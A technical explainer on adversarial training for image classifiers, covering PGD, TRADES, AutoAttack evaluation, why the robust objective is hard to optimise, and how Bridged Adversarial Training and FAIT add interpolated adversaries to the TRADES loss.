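# Training on points between a clean input and its worst-case perturbation: interpolated adversaries in adversarial training

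## Adversarial training and the points between clean and attacked inputs

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier, most often an image classifier, so that small malicious changes to its inputs do not change its predictions. An attack algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the current model's error. The model then trains on the changed images with their correct labels. Standard adversarial training uses only the end point of that search. Since about 2020, several methods have supplemented or replaced the end point with an *interpolated adversary*, which lies part way between it and the clean image.

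### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. If some pixels in a photograph of a cat are made slightly lighter and others slightly darker, a person still sees the same cat, but the classifier may label it a truck.

The *perturbation budget*, ε, limits how much the attacker may change an image. In most of the work discussed here, the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel, but none by more than ε (a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the change). Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets each one move by up to eight levels, and a value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. The permitted inputs form a box around the clean image x. For CIFAR-10, the ten-class set of 32×32 colour pictures used in most of these experiments, that box has 3,072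 dimensions.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and L for a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted x′ with the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimisation, the trainer changes the weights to make this highest loss low on average over the data. If the inner maximum were close to zero for an image, no permitted change to that image could fool the model. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so in practice everyone approximates it.

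### One step of the attack

The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name it climbs the loss, by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one number per colour value, which measures how the loss responds to a small rise in that value. PGD uses only the sign of each number. It raises the colour value by the step size η if a rise would increase the loss and lowers it by η if a rise would reduce the loss, regardless of the size of the effect. The projection Π then clips any value outside the box to the nearest permitted value.

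With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, a colour value that starts at 100 moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if its gradient stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value decreases. Ten steps cover 20 levels and the box is only 16 levels wide, so later steps can undo early ones that turn out badly. The point after the last step is the *PGD adversary*, written x′ from here on.

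Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of this size, starting from a random point in the box. Ten steps have since become the convention. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) still trains its models with ten steps, ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass, which is the main reason adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

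To test how closely PGD approximates the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss. Their training procedure therefore treats x′ as the true maximiser and updates the weights with the gradient of the loss at x′. Danskin's theorem justifies this step for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, though the adversarial loss did fall steadily in their runs. A point halfway to x′ is not even approximately a maximiser, so a method that trains only on such a point needs another justification.

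### PGD-AT and TRADES

A classifier's output p(x) is a list of probabilities, one per class. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class y: CE(p(x), y) = −log p_y(x). The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

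The divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) notes in its definition that the order of p and q matters. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.37 from p to q and about 0.51 from q to p.

PGD-AT, the standard form of adversarial training, minimises cross-entropy on the PGD adversaries and nothing else:

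$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[CE(p(x'), y)\big]$$

The clean image has no term of its own here. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a model can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the clean input wrong already, or it may get the clean input right while the decision boundary, the surface where the top class changes, runs within ε of it. The error under attack is exactly the sum of these two shares. Their method, TRADES, gives each share its own term. In the form most papers now use, it reads:

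$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,CE(p(x), y) + \lambda \cdot KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))\,\big]$$

The cross-entropy term rewards accuracy on clean inputs. The KL term, called the *robustness loss*, penalises any difference between the model's outputs on x and x′. It does not use the label y, so it is zero when the model gives the same wrong output on both. TRADES also searches for x′ by maximising the KL divergence instead of cross-entropy. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at x, which would give PGD no direction to move in, so the search starts from x plus a tiny amount of random noise.

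The *robustness weight* λ sets the balance between the terms. At λ = 0, only ordinary training remains. A very large λ favors a model that gives the same output for every input, which makes it immune to attack but useless. Zhang and colleagues constructed an extreme case on a line where the two classes alternate in stretches of length ε. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but misclassifies all of them under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in both settings.

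The tradeoff is milder on real images. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 and found that raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.3 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 added less than one point of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Each added point of robustness therefore comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy, even while robustness is still well below clean accuracy.

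Notation varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues divide the robustness loss by λ, so a small λ in their paper gives that loss more weight. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, multiply by λ, as in the formula above. Others write β for the multiplier, and *SORA* (2026) gives the conversion for the usual CIFAR-10 setting as β = 1/λ = 6. Here, λ is always a multiplier.

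Wu and colleagues also use an identity to express both objectives as KL divergences. A label places all its probability on a single class, so the cross-entropy CE(p, y) equals the divergence KL(y‖p). PGD-AT therefore minimises the divergence from the label to the attacked output directly. TRADES instead minimises two divergences, one from the label to the clean output and one between the clean and attacked outputs.

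### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

*Clean accuracy* is the share of test images a model classifies correctly without an attack. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The choice of attack matters because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

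PGD can leave that bound very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the problem partly to the fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD stops moving. A designer can cause this by accident by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant, which removes most of the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions.

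Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size and maximises cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not change when the class scores are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it is still classified correctly under all four attacks. Using different kinds of attack matters a good deal. On a defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% of test images correctly classified, while the rescaling-proof attack left none.

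Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points in 13 cases. The drops were comparatively small for PGD-AT and TRADES, from 47.04% to 44.04% for Mądry's PGD-AT model and from 56.43% to 53.08% for the TRADES model.

Adding steps to PGD does not close the gap between its results and AutoAttack's. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES scores 51.59% under 20 steps of PGD, 50.48% under 100 steps and 46.98% under AutoAttack. The two attacks can also rank methods differently. Wu and colleagues measured MART, a method that gives training examples unequal weight, at 52.71% under 100-step PGD and 46.24% under AutoAttack. TRADES-AWP, a variant of TRADES, scored lower than MART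 under PGD, at 51.77%, but higher under AutoAttack, at 48.62%. An AutoAttack figure is therefore much better support for a claim that an interpolated adversary improves robustness than a PGD figure alone.

AutoAttack is still only a minimum test, as Croce and Hein presented it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on it and asked for attacks tailored to individual defences wherever AutoAttack might be too weak. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found on that leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at ε = 8/255. All 98 models in that category average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their average clean accuracy is about 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

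### Interpolated adversaries

An interpolated adversary, x\*, is a point that is more adversarial than the clean input x but less adversarial than the PGD adversary x′. Wu and colleagues impose no other condition on it. There are two common ways to make one.

One is to take a point on the straight line between the two:

$$x^* = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x', \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With α = 0.5, each colour value moves half as far as it does in x′. The whole line lies inside the box, so x\* stays within the budget. The other way is to save a copy of the attack's position after an early step, say the second of ten, which takes no extra computation. If the search began next to x, as in TRADES, two steps of 2/255 have moved each colour value by at most about 4/255. The saved point may not lie on the line, because gradient signs may flip in later steps. If the search began at a random place in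 the box, as in PGD-AT, an early point can already be far from x, and is then intermediate only in how much it raises the loss.

Two methods with similar names interpolate between other things. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) mixes two different training images and their losses, once for clean images and once for attacked ones. Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training averages the model's weights from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next and leaves the inputs alone. It dates back to the preprint *PIAT* (2023) and is described in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

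An interpolated adversary can replace the PGD adversary in training, link the clean and attacked outputs, or add another loss term. Replacement is the most drastic of the three, because x′ then drops out of the loss. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) replaces x′ with a point on the line between the clean and attacked inputs, and chooses α separately for each image. Methods that stop the attack early replace x′ with a point from the attack's path.

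*Bridged Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) and the friendly adversarial interpolation training of Wu and colleagues both use the intermediate point x\* as a link between the clean input x and the attacked input x′. The robustness loss of TRADES compares the model's outputs at x and x′. These methods insert the output at x\* between the two, and still train on x′ at full strength.

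An interpolated adversary can also have its own loss term alongside the PGD adversary's. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) trains on the point where the attack first causes a misclassification, with the correct label, in place of the clean image that earlier methods used. The reasoning was that including clean images in the loss improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness, and that a point just past the decision boundary might keep most of the accuracy gain with less loss of robustness.

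## Why the robust objective is hard to minimise

Researchers use "difficulty" for three different problems in adversarial training. The first is a training loss that stays high, which is what Wu and colleagues mean by it. The second is a bad gradient, which is either so small that the weights hardly move or changes so quickly that a step meant to lower the loss may raise it. The third is a gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images.

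A model can have one of these problems without the others. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which large enough models reached almost zero error on attacked training images, and other work in which extra data narrowed the gap to test images. Training was still much slower than on clean images. A lower training loss is also weak evidence of robustness by itself, because training on any weaker attack lowers it. An interpolated adversary will nearly always reduce the loss, so robustness to the full attack has to be measured separately.

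Finding the worst-case perturbation is also hard, because the loss is generally not concave in the input, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes. The attacker has far fewer variables to adjust than the trainer, so it lacks the many parameters that make networks easier to train than their non-convex losses would suggest. The rest of this section takes the attack as given and covers the trainer's problem.

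### How the budget changes the loss landscape

Liu and colleagues treated ordinary training as adversarial training with a perturbation budget ε of zero and studied how the loss, as a function of the weights, changes as ε grows.

Liu and colleagues began with a linear classifier, in which each class score is a weighted sum of the input values. If all the weights are zero, all K classes get the same probability and the loss is log K whatever the attacker does. They proved that beyond some budget no other weights do better. This is because once the box around an image is wide enough to contain the all-zero image, the attacker can move there. Every linear model gives all classes the same score at that point, so the worst-case loss is at least log K.

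The proof does not carry over to deep networks, whose loss is not convex. For these, Liu and colleagues assumed that the loss on a fixed input is smooth and bounded how much the gradient of the adversarial loss can differ between two sets of weights:

$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the L_θθ term shrinks to zero but the 2εL_θx term does not, because the worst-case input depends on the weights. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case input from one side of the box to the other, a distance of up to 2ε, and the gradient then jumps.

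Their one-dimensional example has a single weight θ, an input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θ falls. Without an attack, the slope of the loss at θ = 0 is 0.5. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker moves x to 1.6 when θ is positive and to 0.4 when it is negative, so the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ crosses zero. With a budget of 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. The loss then rises as θ moves away from zero in either direction, so it is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input.

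Such jumps also remove the guarantee that stochastic gradient descent, with suitable step sizes, drives the gradient to zero on a smooth loss. For the adversarial loss, Liu and colleagues could only bound how often large gradients occur, and the threshold for a large gradient rises with ε.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using perturbation budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, larger budgets gave smaller gradients over the first 2,000 batches. The weights also stayed closer to their starting point, and the training error fell more slowly. Networks usually start with weights near zero, so this resembles the linear case, where a large budget makes zero weights optimal. Over the last 2,000 batches, gradients nearly vanished in ordinary training but were larger at larger budgets, which means that the weights were still oscillating.

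Training can also stall permanently. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that always outputs zero is insensitive to attack, so adversarial training pushes units towards this state. If a whole layer outputs zero for all training images, no gradient passes through it and the model gives the same output for every image. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks at large perturbation budgets.

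*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* also measured *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in its most curved directions, and found that models trained with larger budgets ended in sharper minima. Higher loss values did not cause this, since the average loss at randomly drawn weights was nearly the same without an attack (2.3034) as at 8/255 (2.3071), according to the paper's appendices.

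To check that changes in the attack caused the curvature, Liu and colleagues moved the trained weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at each end. Along a random direction, the perturbations were nearly the same and the robust error did not change. Along the most curved direction, the perturbations differed sharply and the error rose. This correlation fits the proposed mechanism well but does not establish the direction of causation.

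### Raising the budget gradually

If a large budget is most harmful at the start, the obvious remedy is to begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues raised ε from zero over a period of D epochs, either in a straight line or along a cosine curve. At epoch d:

$$\epsilon_{lin} = \epsilon_{max}\frac{d}{D}, \qquad \epsilon_{cos} = \frac{\epsilon_{max}}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

Both schedules are capped at the target budget. On CIFAR-10 the target was 8/255 and ε_max was 16/255, so both schedules reached the target halfway through the period. In a periodic version, the trainer resets the learning rate and the budget after epochs 100 and 150 of 200, saves the model at the end of each period, and combines the three saved models' predictions.

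The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, under 100 steps of AutoAttack's self-tuning PGD (APGD) with the DLR loss, which is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The MNIST perturbation budget is 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | Constant budget | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 85.30 | 86.54 | 86.83 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 41.35 | 41.12 | 41.61 |
| VGG, three models | 43.44 | 44.20 | 44.37 |
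| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 43.40 | 44.23 | 44.55 |
| ResNet-18, three models | 49.02 | 49.46 | 49.32 |

The gains from the schedule are small, about one point for a single ResNet-18 and less than half a point for three. Most of the improvement in the periodic version comes from combining models, which also works with a constant budget. The cosine schedule is slightly worse on a single VGG, by less than the variation between runs, although Liu and colleagues describe the schedules as better in all cases. Clean accuracy sometimes gained more, rising from 71.75% to 76.44% for the single VGG with the linear schedule.

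The stronger evidence comes from settings where ordinary PGD-AT fails. On MNIST, very narrow LeNets failed to converge with a constant budget of 0.4, but the same networks reached competitive robustness with either budget schedule, so good weights existed that training at a constant budget did not find. Gradually raising the learning rate instead of the budget did worse than the budget schedules at a final rate of 0.0001. At higher rates, it sometimes worked well and sometimes failed to converge.

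A budget schedule weakens the attack on every image early in training and restores it later, whereas interpolated adversaries weaken some or all of the training points throughout. Liu and colleagues left open why models trained on attacks weaker than the worst case can resist stronger ones.

### What work from 2026 revises

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, confirm the difficulty and complicate the account of sharpness. For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the worst case has an exact formula. With budget c and weights w, the adversarial loss on one example is

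$$\ln\big(1+e^{-y\,x\cdot w \,+\, c\|w\|_1}\big)$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero. Feng and Paudice built an example with one large feature and a huge number of tiny ones, each smaller than the budget. The weights on the tiny features ought to be zero, but gradient descent keeps overshooting, and the combined cost can outweigh the progress on the large feature.

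For any training length T, one can construct data on which the loss after T steps stays above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. However long training continues, the loss still rises from time to time. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss eventually only falls, and large steps can make it fall faster. The result is a worst case, since the number of features in the constructed data grows roughly as the fourth power of T. On any fixed data set that a linear model can classify robustly, the adversarial loss still falls at a rate of about 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

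Their experiments with neural networks do not fit the simple picture that attacks lead to sharper minima. In ordinary full-batch training with step size η, sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with four kinds of network, it also rose at first but then drifted well below that level. Replacing the attacks with random perturbations reproduced the ordinary pattern, so changes in the loss from step to step do not by themselves explain the decline.

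The experiments are not directly comparable because Feng and Paudice used squared error, the whole training set at each step and mostly single-step attacks, whereas Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy, small batches and ten-step PGD. Still, sharper minima now seem to depend on the training set-up. There is a stronger case that the gradients jump, since both papers derive the jumps from the same cause.

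### Where PGD-AT and TRADES fail on MNIST

Kim and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST at a range of perturbation budgets ε and tested each model with 50-step PGD at its training budget. PGD-AT failed above ε = 0.35, on clean images as well as attacked ones. TRADES worked at somewhat larger budgets, but from ε = 0.4 it gained no robustness, although its clean accuracy stayed high. Lowering the robustness weight from 5 to 1 made little difference.

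The task is still possible at a budget of 0.4, so the failures at this budget come from training. Most MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1), and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.4 cannot push a black pixel above 0.4 or a white one below 0.6. A model that rounded every pixel to the nearer extreme would undo most of the attack.

They also depend on the settings. Kim and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.001, while Liu and colleagues used 0.0001 to train a LeNet at a constant budget of 0.4 and reached the 85.30% in the table above. Training fails at 0.35 with one recipe, but that threshold changes with a different recipe.

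The difference between PGD-AT and TRADES fits the account of early training. When the loss on attacked images gives a weak gradient, TRADES can still learn from its cross-entropy on clean images, but PGD-AT has no other loss term. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the clean term dominates TRADES in the first epochs, which keeps its gradients about as stable as those of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues divided the size of the gradient by the loss over the first 2,000 batches and got smaller values for PGD-AT than for TRADES. These findings don't explain why TRADES then fails to become robust, which Kim and colleagues investigated by looking at its two loss terms.

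### The conflict inside TRADES

The *output margin* M(x) is the probability of the true class minus that of the most likely other class, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Kim and colleagues measured similar robust accuracy for PGD-AT and TRADES on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 53.94% and 52.98% under 50-step PGD. However, many of the margins on attacked images were close to 1 for PGD-AT, but only a few were for TRADES. TRADES also had the smaller divergence between clean and attacked outputs. Kim and colleagues suspected that the robustness loss was keeping the margin small.

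With two classes the argument takes a few lines. Let p be the probability of the correct class on the clean image and p\* its probability on the attacked one. The robustness loss is

$$KL = p\log\frac{p}{p^*} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}$$

and its derivative with respect to p, with p\* held fixed, is

$$\frac{\partial KL}{\partial p} = \log\frac{p}{p^*} - \log\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}$$

An attack that works at all makes p\* smaller than p. The first logarithm is then positive and the second negative, so the derivative is positive, and gradient descent lowers p. The margin is M(x) = 2p − 1, so the gradient with respect to the weights can be written as

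$$\nabla KL = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log\frac{p}{p^*} - \log\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}\Big)\nabla M(x) + c$$

where c collects what comes through p\*. The bracket is the strength of the downward push on the clean margin. With p = 0.9 it is 1.79 if the attack brings the probability down to 0.6, and 3.04 if it brings it down to 0.3. A larger budget contains every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so for fixed weights the strongest attack can only push p\* lower and the bracket higher.

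The remainder c may outweigh the downward push on the clean margin. It equals −(p − p\*)/(p\*(1 − p\*)) times the gradient of p\*, so descent also pushes the attacked probability up. Both probabilities come from the same weights, and a step that raises p\* will often raise p. If a change in the weights moved both by the same amount, then at p = 0.9 and p\* = 0.6 the downward push of 1.79 would exceed the upward push of 1.25, and the clean margin would shrink. With p\* = 0.1, the downward push would be 4.39 and the upward push 8.89, so the margin would grow. The derivation therefore proves that one term pushes the margin down, but not that the margin falls after a full step.

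For more than two classes, Kim and colleagues define the ratio α_i = p_i/p\*_i for each class i and obtain

$$\nabla KL = \sum_i \log\alpha_i\,\nabla p_i + c$$

They assume that the attack lowers the probability of the true class and raises that of class t, the most likely wrong class on the attacked image. Then log α is positive for the true class and negative for t, so descent moves probability from the true class to t on the clean image. Both assumptions held for every CIFAR-10 test image they attacked. When they doubled the attack budget to 16/255 on the same model, trained at 8/255, the log ratios spread further from zero.

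Because c is left open, the argument relies largely on measurements. At the end of each epoch, Kim and colleagues projected the gradient of each loss term onto the direction that increases the clean margin. Descent on the clean cross-entropy pointed towards a larger margin, and descent on the whole robustness loss, including c, pointed towards a smaller one. In the first version of their paper, from 2021, the two terms opposed each other from the third epoch to the fortieth, so on CIFAR-10 the robustness loss usually pushed the margin down. Whether this also caused the MNIST failure at 0.4 is less certain, because Kim and colleagues report only the outcome for that case, not the gradients.

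### A defect or the purpose of the term

A smoothness term is supposed to make a model's outputs more similar on nearby images, which can shrink its margin on clean ones. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.3 on a nearly identical one, training can close the gap by raising the second probability or lowering the first. Lowering the first makes the model less confident on the clean image but need not change the predicted class. PGD-AT and TRADES had almost the same robust accuracy despite their different margins, so a smaller margin does not by itself mean the model is less robust.

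But only one of the two ways helps to classify the attacked image correctly. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) shows that the gradient of the robustness loss splits exactly into two parts, one that moves the attacked output with the clean output held fixed and one that moves the clean output with the attacked output held fixed. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) call the corresponding parts of a similar loss "purification" and "corruption", and try removing the corruption part.

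The loss has two parts, corruption and purification, and compares the network's internal features on clean and attacked images instead of its output probabilities. With both parts, its gradient opposed the classification loss's gradient in more than 40% of the parameters. Training on the corruption part alone produced strong conflict, while training on purification alone largely removed it. Removing the conflict did not consistently improve accuracy, which suggests that the conflict is not simply a defect. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.50% to 45.21%, though both rose slightly in a larger network.

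The benefit was clearer once Waseda and colleagues also changed batch normalisation, the layers that rescale a network's activations using averages over the current batch. With separate averages for clean and attacked images, removing the corruption part raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.35% to 85.51% on clean images and from 47.96% to 49.30% under AutoAttack. They explain the earlier disappointing result by the fact that clean and attacked features drift further apart without the corruption part, so that part had contributed to the smoothing. They also report the same conflict in TRADES, and improvements from a one-sided version of TRADES.

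*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) gives another reason not to treat every update that works against the clean fit as a mistake. For each batch, the method computes three gradients: one on clean images, one on attacked images, and one on attacked images with the weights also perturbed, a technique called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). It tests how a small step along each would change the margin on the attacked images, then chooses the mixture with the best predicted effect. The coefficients must sum to 1 but may be negative, and a radius R limits their size.

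The clean gradient soon received a negative coefficient in nearly every batch. The combined update usually still improved the clean fit, because the gradients on attacked images point partly in the same direction as the clean gradient. Setting the clean gradient's coefficient to zero gave lower accuracy under 20-step PGD than a mildly negative value. On CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, AWP alone reached 82.62% clean accuracy and 51.07% under AutoAttack. ExGrad with R = 0.8 reached 83.75% and 51.25%, but with R = 1.2 it fell to 79.77% and 49.96%, even though accuracy under PGD had risen by almost three points.

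These experiments use different losses from TRADES, so they bear on it only indirectly. They suggest that some pressure against fitting the clean data is useful, but too much lowers both clean accuracy and robustness. Reducing the size of the log ratio between clean and attacked outputs therefore makes more sense than reducing the whole smoothness term, and using an output between the clean and attacked ones is a direct way to do that.

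## Two algorithms that add an intermediate point to the TRADES loss

Bridged adversarial training, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021, and friendly adversarial interpolation training (FAIT), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, both keep the cross-entropy term of TRADES and split its robustness loss in two. With default settings, both minimise

$$CE(p(x), y) + \lambda\,\big[\,KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x^*)) + KL(p(x^*)\,\|\,p(x'))\,\big]$$

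The bracket, where x\* is the intermediate point, is the *split robustness loss*.

Kim and colleagues introduced the split to shrink the log ratio that pushes the clean margin down. Wu and colleagues instead saw TRADES as PGD-AT with the clean output inserted between the label and the attacked output, so FAIT inserts one more output.

### Bridged adversarial training

The algorithm needs labelled images, a model, a perturbation budget, an attack, a robustness weight λ, a path γ and a number of links m. The path is a rule that gives one image for every t between 0 and 1, with γ(0) = x and γ(1) = x′. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

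1. Run the attack on each clean image x to get the PGD adversary x′. On CIFAR-10 this takes ten steps of 2/255.
2. Cut the path into m links, at t = 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.
3. Run the model on all m + 1 images at the ends of the links.
4. Add up the KL divergences across the links, multiply the sum by λ and add the cross-entropy on the clean image.
5. Update the weights by gradient descent on the total.

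The loss in step 4 is

$$CE(p(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} KL\big(p(\gamma(\tfrac{k}{m}))\,\|\,p(\gamma(\tfrac{k+1}{m}))\big)$$

The m links have only m − 1 points between the two ends, although Kim and colleagues describe m as the number of intermediate probabilities. With m = 1 there is no intermediate point, and the loss has the same form as TRADES. The weight λ applies to every link and is not divided by m. The 2021 pseudocode left out λ, although the experiments used a weight of 5, and Kim and colleagues added it in the 2023 journal version.

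By default, the path is the straight line γ(t) = (1 − t)x + tx′ and m is 2, so x\* is the midpoint between the clean image and the PGD adversary. If a colour value is 100 in x and 108 in x′, it is 104 in x\*. With m = 3, the two intermediate images would have values of about 102.7 and 105.3. The network accepts fractional colour values, so these need no rounding.

### Friendly adversarial interpolation training

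FAIT takes its intermediate point from the attack itself. Its extra setting is the interpolation number I, the step after which the trainer saves a copy. For each batch:

1. Add a little random noise to each clean image. Its standard deviation is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a colour level.
2. Run K = 10 steps of PGD, each of which tries to increase the KL divergence from the clean output to the output on the changed image.
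3. After step I, save a copy of the changed image as x\* and let the attack continue.
4. After step K, take the changed image as x′.
5. Compute the loss at the top of this section, average it over the batch and update the weights.

The default is I = 2, but Wu and colleagues tried every value from 1 to 9.

Training on an attack's intermediate images predates FAIT. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) examined the intermediate images of 30-step attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Against undefended classifiers, the attacks' effect levelled off after about five steps, so the paper proposed training on the intermediate images as the attack produced them, in place of the final one. FAIT instead saves an early image because it is weaker than the final one.

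| Default on CIFAR-10 | Bridged adversarial training | FAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate point | Midpoint of the line from x to x′ | Attack's position after step 2 of 10 |
| Attack increases | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
| Attack starts from | Clean image | Clean image plus slight noise |
| Robustness weight λ | 5 | 12 |

### Where the two points lie

At ε = 8/255, every colour value in the midpoint is within four levels of its clean value. FAIT's second image is about as close, but the starting noise can put a few values almost five levels away, because the largest noise value among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image is typically close to one level.

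The points can differ even though their distances are similar. The table follows two colour values that start at 100, ignoring the noise. The first value's gradient stays positive throughout the attack, while the second's turns negative after step 2.

| Gradient | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays positive | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 104 |
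| Turns negative | 102 | 104 | 102 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 92 | 96 |

Both algorithms give 104 for the first colour value. For the second, FAIT gives 104 and bridged training gives 96, which are on opposite sides of the clean value. If no gradient changed sign anywhere in the image, the two intermediate points would be the same.

The first row also shows why the value of I should be small. A colour value can reach the edge of the budget at step 4. If every gradient kept its sign, all images from step 4 onwards would be identical to x′. The divergence from x\* to x′ would then be zero, and FAIT's loss would equal the TRADES loss. A late copy differs from x′ only in colour values that changed after the copy was made.

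Unlike FAIT's point, the midpoint adapts to the budget. Kim and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 with ten steps of 2/255. The midpoint can then be 8/255 from the clean image, while a copy from step 2 would be only about 4/255 away, a quarter of the budget. On MNIST they used steps of 0.02 and budgets up to 0.45, so the midpoint can be 0.225 away and a copy from step 2 only about 0.04. Anyone using FAIT with a different budget or step size would have to choose I again.

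Neither algorithm checks the model's output at x\*. The model's output at the midpoint between two images is not necessarily halfway between its outputs for those images, since the probability of the correct class may hardly change over the first half of the line between them and fall sharply over the second.

### Why an attack's path bends

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, which restricts the directions it can take. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that with two colour values, every step before the projection is at a multiple of 45°. If the gradient is (3, 1), the loss rises fastest at about 18°, but PGD moves at 45°. An attack that ends eight levels to the right and two levels up must have changed direction on the way, because such steps in a single direction cannot lead there.

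The projection also bends the attack's path. When a colour value reaches the edge of the perturbation budget, it stops changing, but others may still change, and the attack then moves along a side of the box of allowed perturbations.

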